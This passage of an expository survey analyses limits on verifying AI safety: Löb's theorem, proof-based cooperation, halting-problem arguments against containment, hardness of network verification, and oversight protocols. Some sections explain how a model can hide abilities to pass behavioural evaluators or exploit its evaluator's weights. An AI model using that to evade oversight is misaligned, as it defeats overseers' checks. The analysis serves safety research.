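*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers programs that estimate how likely a claim is from incomplete arguments. It describes as plausible that such a program could trust itself, so that an argument that a good argument exists would be enough to change its estimate. But the program's approval of a successor would be weaker than a proof, because its estimates can be revised. For example, if it estimated that its own axioms were probably consistent and then found a contradiction, it would have to revise that estimate.

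*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also avoids exact self-verification in its theory of self-improving AI, by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. If the company accepted this, it would have to renew its approval each time the period ended, and nothing would rule out a harmful action afterwards.

The theorem concerns agents that act only on proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* attributes AI's recent success to a shift from logic-based systems to statistical learning. A system that learned its behaviour from data does not face the Löbian obstacle in this form, but it also doesn't produce proofs about its successors.

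Finally, one can change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) develops logics for reasoning about an agent's own beliefs in which Löb's theorem does not hold. This removes the obstacle but also a useful tool, since Löb's theorem lets two programs verify each other in a case where neither seems able to verify the other first. The paper leaves open whether agents using its logics could do the same.

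### Two programs that prove each other's cooperation

Suppose two companies each have a file manager that could store a backup of the other company's archive. Each company starts with one unit, loses one if it stores a backup for the other, and gains two if the other stores one for it. The table gives each company's total, with the first company's total first.

| | Second company stores | Second company refuses |
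|---|---|---|
| First company stores | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First company refuses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs Critch uses. Storing counts as cooperating and refusing as defecting. Each company does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The situation changes if each file manager can read the other's text before deciding. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a program that cooperates exactly when the opponent's text is identical to its own. Two copies of it cooperate, and an opponent gains nothing by using a different program. But adding a comment to one copy, or translating it into another programming language, makes both defect.

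A program called FairBot uses proof instead:

```
fairbot(opponent):
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that opponent cooperates with fairbot
    if the search finds one:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

FairBot can't be exploited if S is sound, because S then has no proof that a defecting opponent cooperates. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. One might instead expect both searches to run to their limit and both copies to defect, because each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Critch reports that he and all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got this wrong at first.

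The reason is easiest to see if the search has no limit. Take two programs, A and B, whose code may be completely different. A cooperates if S proves that B cooperates, and B cooperates if S proves that A cooperates. Let p be the statement "A and B both cooperate".

1. Suppose that S proves p. Then S also proves each half of p, namely that A cooperates and that B cooperates.
2. Since S proves that B cooperates, A's rule makes A cooperate. Since S proves that A cooperates, B's rule makes B cooperate.
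3. So if S proves p, then p is true. This argument uses only the two programs' rules, so S can carry it out by examining their texts. S therefore proves □p → p.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves p.
5. A's search finds a proof that B cooperates, B's search finds a proof that A cooperates, and both cooperate.

Neither program has to trust the other without proof, because the proof does not depend on either of them having acted first. Step 3 also shows why Löb's theorem helps here, although it was an obstacle before. Version 1 of the file manager needed a guarantee that a proof of harmlessness implies harmlessness, and only the soundness of S connected the two. Here the connection is built into the programs, which cooperate because the proof exists.

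*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a derivation of this kind for two copies of FairBot and treats the pair as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. With the payoffs above, a company that replaces its FairBot with a program that always defects gets 1 instead of 2, because the other company's FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and also defects.

### Cooperation with a limited search

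*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studied idealised programs that search for proofs of any length. Nobody could run them on a computer, because a search that found no proof would never end, so the program would never defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which he also published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

Let □ₙp mean that S has a proof of p with at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of FairBot with limit k cooperate". Suppose S proves □ₙp(k) → p(k) for every k, where n = f(k) grows fast enough with k. Then, by Critch's theorem, S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

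What counts as "fast enough" depends on how long the proof has to be. The proof first establishes p(k) for all k above the threshold, with a general argument whose length doesn't depend on k. It then applies that argument to a particular k, which requires writing k down. The number 10^100 takes only 333 binary digits, so the proof's length grows roughly with the logarithm of k, while FairBot's limit is k itself.

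One step of the proof of Löb's theorem also requires S to prove that it has a certain proof, and this second proof may be longer than the first. Critch's condition allows for the extra length. He expects the second proof's length to be roughly proportional to the first's in proof systems designed for easy checking. In that case, any limit that grows faster than the logarithm of k is enough.

Two copies of FairBot meet the theorem's main assumption because S can prove from their code that, if there is a proof of at most k characters that they cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. They therefore cooperate for all k above the threshold. If k is too small for any such proof to fit, both defect.

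Critch extends the result to programs that differ from each other, including programs that come from different programmers and use different search limits. He calls a program *G-fair* if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates. The permitted length is k plus an allowance G that increases with the length of the opponent's text, since a proof about a longer program may need to be longer. If the allowance grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both their limits are high enough. With efficient proof checking, an allowance somewhat greater than six times the square of the opponent's length grows fast enough.

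These results limit the length of the proof but not the time it takes to find it. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so trying all texts of even a few hundred characters is far beyond any computer. The theorem also gives no value for the threshold. In practice, the two companies would do better to write the proof themselves and supply it with their programs, as in proof-carrying code, so that each file manager would only have to check it.

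*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) continues this work with other simple programs that use proofs to reason about each other, and conjectures that some of the results might carry over to human institutions.

### How the target uses the verdict

Critch's theorem also applies to the original question about the company's archive. Consider a target that searches for a proof of its own harmlessness:

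```
willing(k):
    search all texts of up to k characters for a proof
        that willing(k) never prints X
    if the search finds one:
        stop
    else:
        print X
```

If there is a short enough proof that the program is harmless, the program finds it and stops without printing X. S can prove this from the program's text. By Critch's theorem, S therefore proves that `willing(k)` is harmless for all large enough k. The search then finds a proof, so the last line, which would erase the archive, never runs.

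A program with the two outcomes swapped prints X if it finds a proof of its own harmlessness and stops if it doesn't. Like the targets Pérez-Acle built against sound checkers, this program is harmless if S is sound, but a checker limited to proofs of k characters can never approve it. A checker with a much higher limit could approve it by going through the entire failed search.

The two programs use the same proof system and search the same texts, so both are as powerful as a checker that searches up to the same limit. The checker can verify the program that complies with a favourable verdict but not the one that acts against it. Equal power therefore doesn't prevent verification by itself. It lets the target obtain the checker's verdict, and whether the checker can still verify the target depends on how the target responds to that verdict.

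For the company, this is useful mainly when the supplier wants the program to pass. Such a supplier can write the program so that it never uses a verdict, or so that its response to one is easy to analyze with a proof. But a supplier with other intentions can deliver a program that does the opposite of what the verdict predicts, and the company may not be able to tell the two kinds of program apart when the relevant lines are a small part of a much longer text.

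## Arguments that the safety of AI systems cannot be verified

A supplier who wants a program to pass can write it so that a checker can follow it. Several papers argue that nobody will be able to do this for advanced AI, and most of them base the argument on the halting problem. They share four premises:

- The AI system can run any program.
- Safety is a semantic property.
- The checker must be right about every system.
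- The guarantee has no time limit.

If all four premises are true, Rice's theorem implies that no checker can decide whether a system is safe. Nobody disputes this inference, but people disagree about whether the premises describe the AI systems developers build and the guarantees anyone needs.

### The harming problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They define a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on input D harms humans. The input may be as complex as the state of the world. They prove that no checker can compute Harm for all programs and inputs. The proof uses the same reduction from the halting problem as the one for the company's archive, but replaces printing X with an operation that harms humans.

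This theorem covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI's program can simulate a universal Turing machine and that its language contains at least one harmful operation.

The argument assumes that the file manager can simulate a universal machine and that its programming language includes an erase command, which is slightly too weak. Suppose the file manager contains an interpreter that runs any program a user submits, but no part of the file manager ever issues an erase command, whatever the interpreter returns. This file manager meets both conditions, yet a checker can certify from its code that the archive is safe. The argument needs a file manager that would carry out the instruction "run this program, and if it stops, erase the archive". Whether such a system will erase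 the archive on a given input is undecidable, even if the system itself never changes, because the input can contain any program.

In the theorem, harm is a single operation, so safety is a semantic property by definition. In practice, whether an action harms anyone also depends on the world, but this makes the checker's task harder, so disputing the premise does little to weaken the argument.

The title of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper claims more than its theorem proves. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. The second condition makes containment impossible, because without it a company could prevent all harm by never switching the machine on. They also write that the best one can hope for in practice is a small but positive error rate. That is true of checkers that always answer, but a checker that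 may return "don't know" can avoid every false approval.

Even a paper that considers powerful AI impossible to contain, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

### Whether a language model can run any program

Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and passes it through a fixed number of layers. Some layers use *attention*, which gives each position an average of information from other positions, weighted by how well the positions match. The final layer's output determines the next token.

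A transformer cannot run an arbitrary program in a single pass, because every pass ends after the same number of layers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) states that if a transformer has fixed depth and its numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in one pass. These are the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve if their gates can count, and Turing machines can solve far more.

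A model becomes more powerful when it writes tokens and reads them back, because the text can then serve as a Turing machine's tape. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) encodes a Turing machine's whole configuration in a summary that the model writes and then continues from. In the summary, a hat marks each symbol that a head is scanning.

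Proofs of this kind let the text grow without limit, and many also let the numerical precision grow, though this growth can be tiny. In one setting of the construction with summaries, the model rounds its internal values but computes attention weights exactly. The number of exponent bits then grows with log log log of the length, which is about 3 for a length of 10^100. Rounding can even help a model read from exactly one position. In a construction from *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), the matching scores are so far apart that every weight except the largest rounds to zero.

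The assumption of unlimited text is a bigger idealisation. A deployed model can read only a fixed number of tokens at once, its *context window*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are 10^5,000 possible full windows. A model that always picks the most likely next token is therefore a finite-state machine, and a checker can in principle determine everything it will ever write. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that deployed models with fixed windows and finite precision are not Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires.

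In an *agent* that can save files and run code, the model acts as the finite rule table and the disk acts as the tape. Such an agent can run any program that fits in its storage, and if the company can keep adding storage, the agent is as powerful as any other computer. So the premise that the system can run any program is fair for agents, even though it is false for the model alone.

The developer still decides what those programs may access. An agent can be able to run any Python program without having permission to write to the archive. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restrictions on the class of programs because they expect superintelligent machines to use Turing-complete languages, powerful sensors and data about the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Those problems may well require very general computation, but that does not mean the result of any computation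 must be able to trigger any action. A particular program can also be verified even if it is written in a general-purpose language, as the proof about seL4's C code shows.

### How hard it is to check a finite network

For a finite model, the question is how long an exact check takes. The simplest case is a *ReLU network*, which has no attention. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A typical check determines whether any input within a given range pushes the output past a given limit. As Agarwal reports, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

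A violation is easy to confirm once someone supplies an input that causes it, but finding one can be hard because a network can imitate a logical formula. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that receives a + b − 1 outputs 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − a represents "not a". Extra units can handle inputs between 0 and 1, so a fast method for finding violations would also determine whether any assignment makes a given formula true. A checker can try every combination of on and off units, but 300 units have about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

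The claim that no input causes a violation is *co-NP-complete*, the counterpart of NP-complete for claims whose falsehood has a short certificate. As with programs that never print X, a violation has a certificate, but nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would work for every safe network. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims the same worst-case complexity for verifying the safety of sufficiently flexible AI policies, and warns that a check could take longer than the age of the universe.

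For transformers, the difficulty of verification depends heavily on whether input length is limited. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that when it is limited, deciding whether a forbidden output never occurs is co-NP-complete, even with only two attention layers. The paper also cites a 2026 theorem by Sälzer and colleagues that, when inputs can be any length, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-layer transformer accepts any text at all. It is not known whether this also holds for one layer. One pass of such a model is quick to compute, but that does not make its properties decidable. Context-free grammars also have undecidable properties, even though checking a single string against one is quick.

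If the model's numbers have fixed precision, the problem becomes decidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies simplified transformers in which each position attends only to its best match. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which places the problem among the hardest that a machine can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

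The proof uses the fact that a small transformer can check a very long list. For N = 4, the list contains the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, each followed by a symbol. The transformer can check that no number is missing and that neighbouring symbols are allowed to be adjacent. A list of all N-digit binary numbers describes a tape with 2^N squares, so a transformer whose size is only polynomial in N can check the run of a machine with exponential memory. The length of the shortest text it accepts can grow doubly exponentially with N. For N = 10, 2^(2^N) has 309 digits.

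| System | Inputs | Does any input lead to the forbidden output? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Within given limits | NP-complete |
| Two-layer transformer, finite precision | Limited length | NP-complete |
| Best-match transformer, fixed precision | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Two-layer transformer with weighted averages | Any length | Undecidable |

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the EXPSPACE result as one reason why nobody can solve alignment, but acknowledges that such results concern the worst case. They also concern prompts too long to fit in any deployed model's context window. Deciding whether a harmful prompt exists that does fit is in NP, because anyone can check a proposed prompt by running the model once. Even so, no known method can answer that question quickly in every case.

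Tools exist for checking smaller networks. According to Agarwal, solvers such as Marabou give exact answers but may take exponential time. Other tools, such as α-β-CROWN, propagate bounds on values through the network. They are fast and never wrongly approve a network, but like the eBPF verifier, they may fail to approve a safe one. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that researchers have done much less for transformers.

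### Choosing which system to build

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to the premise that the checker must be right about every system. It points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers need to understand the particular program they are working on, and they can write it so that it is easy to analyse. They can also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but nobody concludes from this that people choose their actions arbitrarily.

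This objection is correct about the theorem. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That may be true, but the five-line Goldbach program shows that it is easy to write one whose outcome nobody can currently predict. CSER also accepts that complex AI systems may have unintended consequences in practice.

A defender of the impossibility argument can reply that AI developers, unlike seL4's developers, don't write the rules that their finished system follows. They choose a network design, training data and an objective, and an optimisation procedure then sets the parameters, which may number in the billions. The developers therefore can't arrange the rules to make a proof easy.

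The reply describes the practical difficulty well, but it does not show that the theorem rules out verifying a trained model. A trained model is a single program, and one of the two possible verdicts on any single program is correct. The developers lack a justification for either verdict, but the theorem does not show that none exists. They could also train many candidates and use only one that a sound checker approves, though whether any approved model would be useful is an empirical question.

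Changes after approval are a more serious problem for the objection. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi designs an agent that accepts correction and shutdown, then considers adversaries who overwrite its values. The overseer may then face any program. Nayebi proves, by the same reduction from the halting problem, that no checker can decide for every such agent and environment whether the agent will ever misbehave.

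The company can avoid this problem if the system is not supposed to change. It can compare the installed text with the approved text and refuse to run the system if they differ, without having to predict its behaviour. This does not work for a system that has to keep changing, for example because it learns on the job.

### Oversight protocols as oracles

Nayebi also argues that stronger oversight cannot overcome the limit. Suppose an oracle can answer whether any given text is a valid transcript under the rules of an oversight protocol such as debate. Nayebi's corollary states that no machine with this oracle can decide whether agents that query the same oracle will ever misbehave.

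This is the diagonal argument with an oracle on both sides. For debate, the argument adds nothing to the ordinary halting theorem, because a program can replay any finite debate and check whether it followed the rules. Nayebi's appendix classifies debate transcripts as decidable for this reason, along with those of *amplification*, a method that breaks a question into smaller ones. An ordinary program can therefore compute all the oracle's answers, so agents with the oracle can do no more than agents without it.

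Two of the protocols that Nayebi considers, including prover-estimator debate, get a more powerful oracle only because Nayebi allows the replay to include questions about whether programs halt. The published protocol for prover-estimator debate does not need a halting oracle.

How hard it is to check transcripts is also a poor measure of what a protocol can establish, because debate is meant to let a judge reach conclusions the judge could not reach alone.

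The corollary also assumes that the agents can use the overseer's oracle, so it does not rule out perfect oversight of agents without the oracle. Nayebi's proof builds an agent that simulates an arbitrary program and passes the program's queries to the oracle. An agent without the oracle could not do this, and an overseer with a halting oracle could determine with a single query whether such an agent ever performs a forbidden action.

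Nayebi also assigns the problem to the wrong level of the arithmetical hierarchy. For an oracle at level Σk, the paper places the set of agents that misbehave at Πk+1. The derivation starts from the statement that *for every* time t, no permitted run of length t contains a violation, but this describes the agents that never misbehave. An agent misbehaves if *there is* a time t at which a violation occurs, so the set should be at Σk+1.

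The case without an oracle confirms this. Misbehaving at some point is a Σ1 property, like halting. If it were also Π1, it would be decidable, which Nayebi's theorem rules out. The corollary's main claim still holds, because the set is undecidable at either level. But the level affects what an overseer can do. An overseer can eventually detect every agent that misbehaves, but cannot eventually confirm that every well-behaved agent will never misbehave. It could do the latter if the property were Π1.

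### A guarantee for a limited number of steps

For practical use, Nayebi drops the premise that the guarantee has no time limit, and counts an agent as safe if it has zero probability of misbehaving within the first H steps. Nayebi claims that a randomised checker can decide this in polynomial time. The checker runs the agent many times in a simulated environment, adds noise to the results to protect private data, and outputs "safe" if the estimated probability of misbehaviour is below 1/4.

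This procedure does not decide the stated property. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten is unsafe by the definition, but with enough runs it will almost certainly pass. A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because no fixed number of runs can distinguish a probability of zero from a sufficiently small one.

A different method is unlikely to succeed either. For any logical formula, one can define an agent that chooses truth values for the formula's variables at random and misbehaves if they make the formula true. This agent has zero probability of misbehaving exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A fast randomised checker for Nayebi's property would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. Few complexity theorists believe such a method exists.

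Repeated runs support a weaker claim. If an agent completes 3,000 independent runs without a violation, the company can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation is below 0.1% per run. This bound covers only the first H steps in the simulated environment, not later steps or a real environment that differs from the simulation.

### A checker that may only ask questions

Agarwal proposes that no checker can be sound, complete and *tractable* at once. A tractable checker's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Any two of these properties are possible together. Exact solvers are sound and complete, bound-propagation tools are sound and tractable, and a checker that approves everything is complete and tractable.

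Part of the trilemma follows from the NP-completeness result, on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time. The other part is what Agarwal calls the statistical barrier. A fast checker can try only finitely many inputs, and for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same outputs. The checker must give both systems the same verdict, so a sound checker must reject both and is therefore not complete.

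Agarwal illustrates this with systems that have a single parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Given a number x in the same range, the system outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, that is, if θ is at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between these two numbers. A checker that tests only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish them.

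A checker that has the system's description can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This method is sound, complete and fast. Under Agarwal's definition, the checker has the system itself, but the proof of the statistical barrier uses only the system's outputs.

Even a checker with access only to outputs can do well in this example. It tests x = 0.05 and approves the system if the output is 1. This single test gives the right verdict for every θ except exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that a checker with n tests must wrongly reject a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but in the proof the boundary between aligned and misaligned is set after the tests are chosen, whereas the property to be checked is normally known beforehand.

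A general argument also shows that the statistical barrier cannot apply to checkers that read parameters, at least not by so short a proof. If P were equal to NP, a sound, complete and fast checker would exist for the properties of ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues studied. A proof that no such checker exists would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which is a major open problem in computer science. When considering the possibility that P = NP, Agarwal assumes that a checker is complete and then concludes that it is incomplete.

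Outside testers who can send prompts to a model but cannot see its parameters have no practical way to check every input. Suppose a model that manages files erases the archive only if it receives a particular password of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords, so a tester who has tried a billion of them has learned almost nothing about the rest. Testers who can see the parameters don't have to rely on guessing, although the hardness results suggest that no fast method will find every such password.

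### One finite machine and all finite machines

Melo and colleagues argued that developers could make alignment decidable by building AI systems that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that making systems finite does not solve the problem, and derives another trilemma between soundness, completeness and tractability. The reply relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical sentence is true of at least one finite structure, or whether it is true of all of them. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a finite grid of times and tape squares, the starting position, the machine's rules and its arrival in a halting state. Some finite grid makes this sentence true exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could decide such sentences would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

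But the company will run its file manager on one computer. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can decide a property of one fixed finite structure by exhaustive search. This also works for any finite collection, such as all machines with up to a given amount of memory. The theorem applies only if the guarantee has to cover finite machines of every size.

Gumbau Mezquita considers such a guarantee necessary because a system that modifies itself may move to a configuration nobody expected. But the company could require a new check before each move. It could also look for a proof that covers machines of every size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for all sentences, but particular sentences can still have easy proofs. For example, a Turing machine without a rule that prints X never prints X, however much tape it uses.

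Exhaustive search can take too long. Gumbau Mezquita states that checking one finite structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. This assumes that safety specifications need a very expressive logic, which the paper asserts without proving. The company's own specification needs only a search through the controller's states, which is hard only because the number of states grows exponentially with memory.

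### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a rule that turns each program into its next version. A program *preserves* safety under the rule if it and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide which programs preserve safety.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can decide whether a system's next version will be safe, even when the current version is known to be safe. Only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing could then have a lasting safety certificate, and such a system would no longer be general.

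An example in the paper contradicts this conclusion. In it, a program is safe if it returns a value for every input. The next version returns whatever the current version returns for input 0, and runs forever on every other input. The next version is therefore never safe, so a checker can answer "no" every time without reading anything. No algorithm can decide whether the *current* version is safe in this example, but the conclusion assumes that somebody already knows this.

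The theorem as stated also does not cover the company's prohibition. It requires a program that never returns anything to count as unsafe, but such a program may leave the archive alone forever and so obey the prohibition. A similar theorem for prohibitions would need different conditions on the rule.

A weaker conclusion is correct: no algorithm can decide, for every harmless system, whether its next version will also be harmless. Suppose version 1 stores the text of some program p without running it, and the update rule produces a version 2 that runs p and then erases the archive. Version 1 is clearly harmless, but version 2 is harmless exactly when p runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every p.

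For other update rules, a lasting guarantee is easy to give. Suppose each version of the file manager is a rule table, and a fixed gatekeeper outside the file manager installs a new version only if no rule in its table prints X. No version will ever erase the archive, though each may otherwise behave completely differently from the last.

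## AI evaluators built from the same kind of model as the system they test

A gatekeeper that searches a rule table for X can protect the archive, but it can't judge whether a summary of the archive is accurate or whether a plan to reorganise it makes sense. Developers use AI models for many such judgments. Suppose the company's file manager is now an AI agent, and another AI model reviews its actions. If both are built from the same kind of model, the reviewer is a *same-class evaluator*. The halting theorem and the chance that both models make the same mistakes seem to count against this arrangement, but the two objections rely on different senses of "same".

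### Four senses of "same"

Two models have the *same weights* if all their learned parameters are equal, as when the company runs one copy of a model to manage the files and another to review the work. The copies may still behave differently because they can have different instructions and tools.

Models of the *same family* are related models from one developer, usually in several sizes. Researchers define families differently. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues put all sizes of a model in one family, but count the versions before and after the final stages of training as separate families because they often behave very differently.

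Two models have the *same measured ability* if they get similar scores on some test, but they may still behave differently. Goel, Strüber and colleagues point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that two models that are each right half the time may fail on completely different questions.

Finally, two systems are in the *same formal class* if they can answer the same questions given unlimited time and storage. Any two AI agents that can run code and obtain more storage are in the same formal class, regardless of their size or who built them.

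The halting theorem and Rice's theorem depend only on the checker's formal class, so they rule out a perfect checker for all programs whether it is a copy of the target, a rival developer's model, a model a thousand times larger or a handwritten program. They therefore give the company no reason to avoid an evaluator from the same family or to expect a larger one to escape the limit. A larger evaluator can do better when time and memory are limited, but only because it has more of both.

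Sharing weights makes one step of the diagonal argument easier. A target that contradicts its evaluator needs a working copy of the evaluator, and a target with the same weights already contains most of one. It would still need the evaluator's instructions and tools, and it could not reproduce any of the evaluator's random choices that it had not seen. Using an evaluator from another model family gives limited protection, since a target that can run code could download the evaluator if its weights are public.

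### Whether a supervisor must be as general as its target

Gumbau Mezquita uses the formal sense of "same" in an argument about towers of supervisors, in which an AI system M1 supervises M0, M2 supervises M1, and so on. According to the argument, a supervisor can verify everything a general system might do only if it is general too, meaning that it can run any program. But then nobody can certify the supervisor either. Adding M3 to check M2 leaves M3 unchecked, so the top of every finite tower is uncertified, and an infinite tower has no level at which the question becomes decidable.

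Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that plans such as debate can't have an overseer that is both certifiable and strong enough to notice every violation.

A supervisor does not have to be general to check the company's original property adequately. A checker that searches a rule table for X only has to read the table once, which a finite automaton can do. This checker is in a weaker formal class than most of its targets, but its approvals are always right, even for a universal machine.

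Gumbau Mezquita reaches the premise by assuming that a weak supervisor observes only the target's responses to a fixed set of inputs, so a violation can always occur on some input outside the set. This is true of testing, but a checker that reads a program's text or verifies a proof can draw conclusions about untested inputs.

By Rice's theorem, no Turing machine, however general, can verify everything about arbitrary Turing machines, so no supervisor can meet that standard. A supervisor much simpler than its target may still meet an achievable standard, such as never approving a harmful system and approving enough useful ones.

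The theorem about towers also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, under an update rule that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. The argument for generality doesn't require supervisors to rewrite themselves, and the company can freeze its evaluator's weights.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that updates can destroy P, the safety property the supervisor looks for in its target, but concludes that no algorithm can decide whether updates preserve the supervisor's accuracy. Accuracy is a different property and would need its own assumption.

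Every chain of checkers still ends with one that no other checker has approved, but later checkers don't have to be more powerful than earlier ones. An AI evaluator could write a proof that the file manager leaves the archive alone, a small program could check the proof, and people could study the small program, as researchers did with the proof checker for eBPF. Each checker is simpler than the one before it, so the part that people have to trust may be small enough to understand.

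### What an evaluator can tell apart

The formal class doesn't show how a particular evaluator compares with a particular target. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a theory of that comparison, starting from the inputs that a system can't tell apart. A system has to respond in the same way to inputs that look identical to it. Grouping these inputs together gives the system's *partition*. One partition is at least as fine as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates.

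In Mahran's worked example, each input is a solution to a problem, with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible inputs. Under its grading rules, the evaluator considers only the final answer. In the *echo test*, the evaluator sends the examinee a solution and accepts any reply that it sees as the same. The table shows how four examinees do if they try to pass.

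| Can the examinee read the reasoning? | Does it misread 8 as 3? | Result of the echo test |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Passes on all 20 inputs |
| No | No | Passes on all 20 inputs |
| Yes | Yes | Fails on at least one input |
| No | Yes | Fails on at least one input |

An examinee that misreads 8 as 3 gives the same reply to two solutions that differ only in that digit. At least one of the replies is wrong, and the evaluator sees the error because it can tell 3 from 8. But an examinee that can read the reasoning can hide that ability. For example, if it answers every solution ending in 7 with "valid, 7", its replies match those of an examinee that can't read the reasoning.

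The general result holds for the same reason. If the examinee's partition is at least as fine as the evaluator's, the examinee can work out which of the evaluator's groups an input belongs to and respond using only that information. It can therefore pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as every input has an acceptable reply. Passing shows that the examinee can make at least the distinctions the test requires, but never rules out that it can make more.

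A failed echo test can also be misleading. If the company treats failure as a sign that a model is hiding its abilities, it will flag the two examinees that honestly confuse 3 with 8 and miss the one that can read the reasoning well but hides that ability.

A target with the same weights, instructions and tools as its evaluator also has the same partition. It can therefore pass every test of this kind, so the evaluator can't use such tests to show that the target lacks an ability. An evaluator with a finer partition would catch some attempts at concealment. But Mahran also proves that no evaluator that only observes behaviour can detect a model's exact imitation of a weaker one, however fine the evaluator's partition is.

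Adding another evaluator helps only if it can distinguish two inputs that the existing evaluators cannot tell apart. In the example, an evaluator that reads the reasoning and ignores the final answer would help, even though it is useless by itself for checking answers. Running the original evaluator ten more times would not help, because every run would fail to distinguish the same inputs.

The theory has a serious limitation when applied to language models, which Mahran partly acknowledges. It treats copying inputs verbatim as a way of distinguishing them, so a model that can copy its prompt has the finest possible partition and passes the echo test without understanding anything. By this standard, a capable evaluator already distinguishes any two solutions it can copy. If it approves a wrong one, the cause is a lack of competence, and the theory doesn't predict how often this will happen,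 so the error rate has to be measured.

### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues used the answers hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if errors were random |
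|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than chance because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. But agreement also depended on which models Kim and colleagues compared. With other characteristics held constant, agreement on errors was 6.6 percentage points higher on the Hugging Face leaderboard if both models came from the same company, and 7.6 points higher if they had the same basic architecture. On Helm, agreement was 2.2 points higher for models from the same company.

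More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Using an evaluator from another developer therefore removes only a small part of the overlap in errors.

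A larger panel may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse, because it gave the weakest models as much influence as the strongest. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper presents this as evidence that the models collectively know the answers, but the evidence is weak because, on questions with four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

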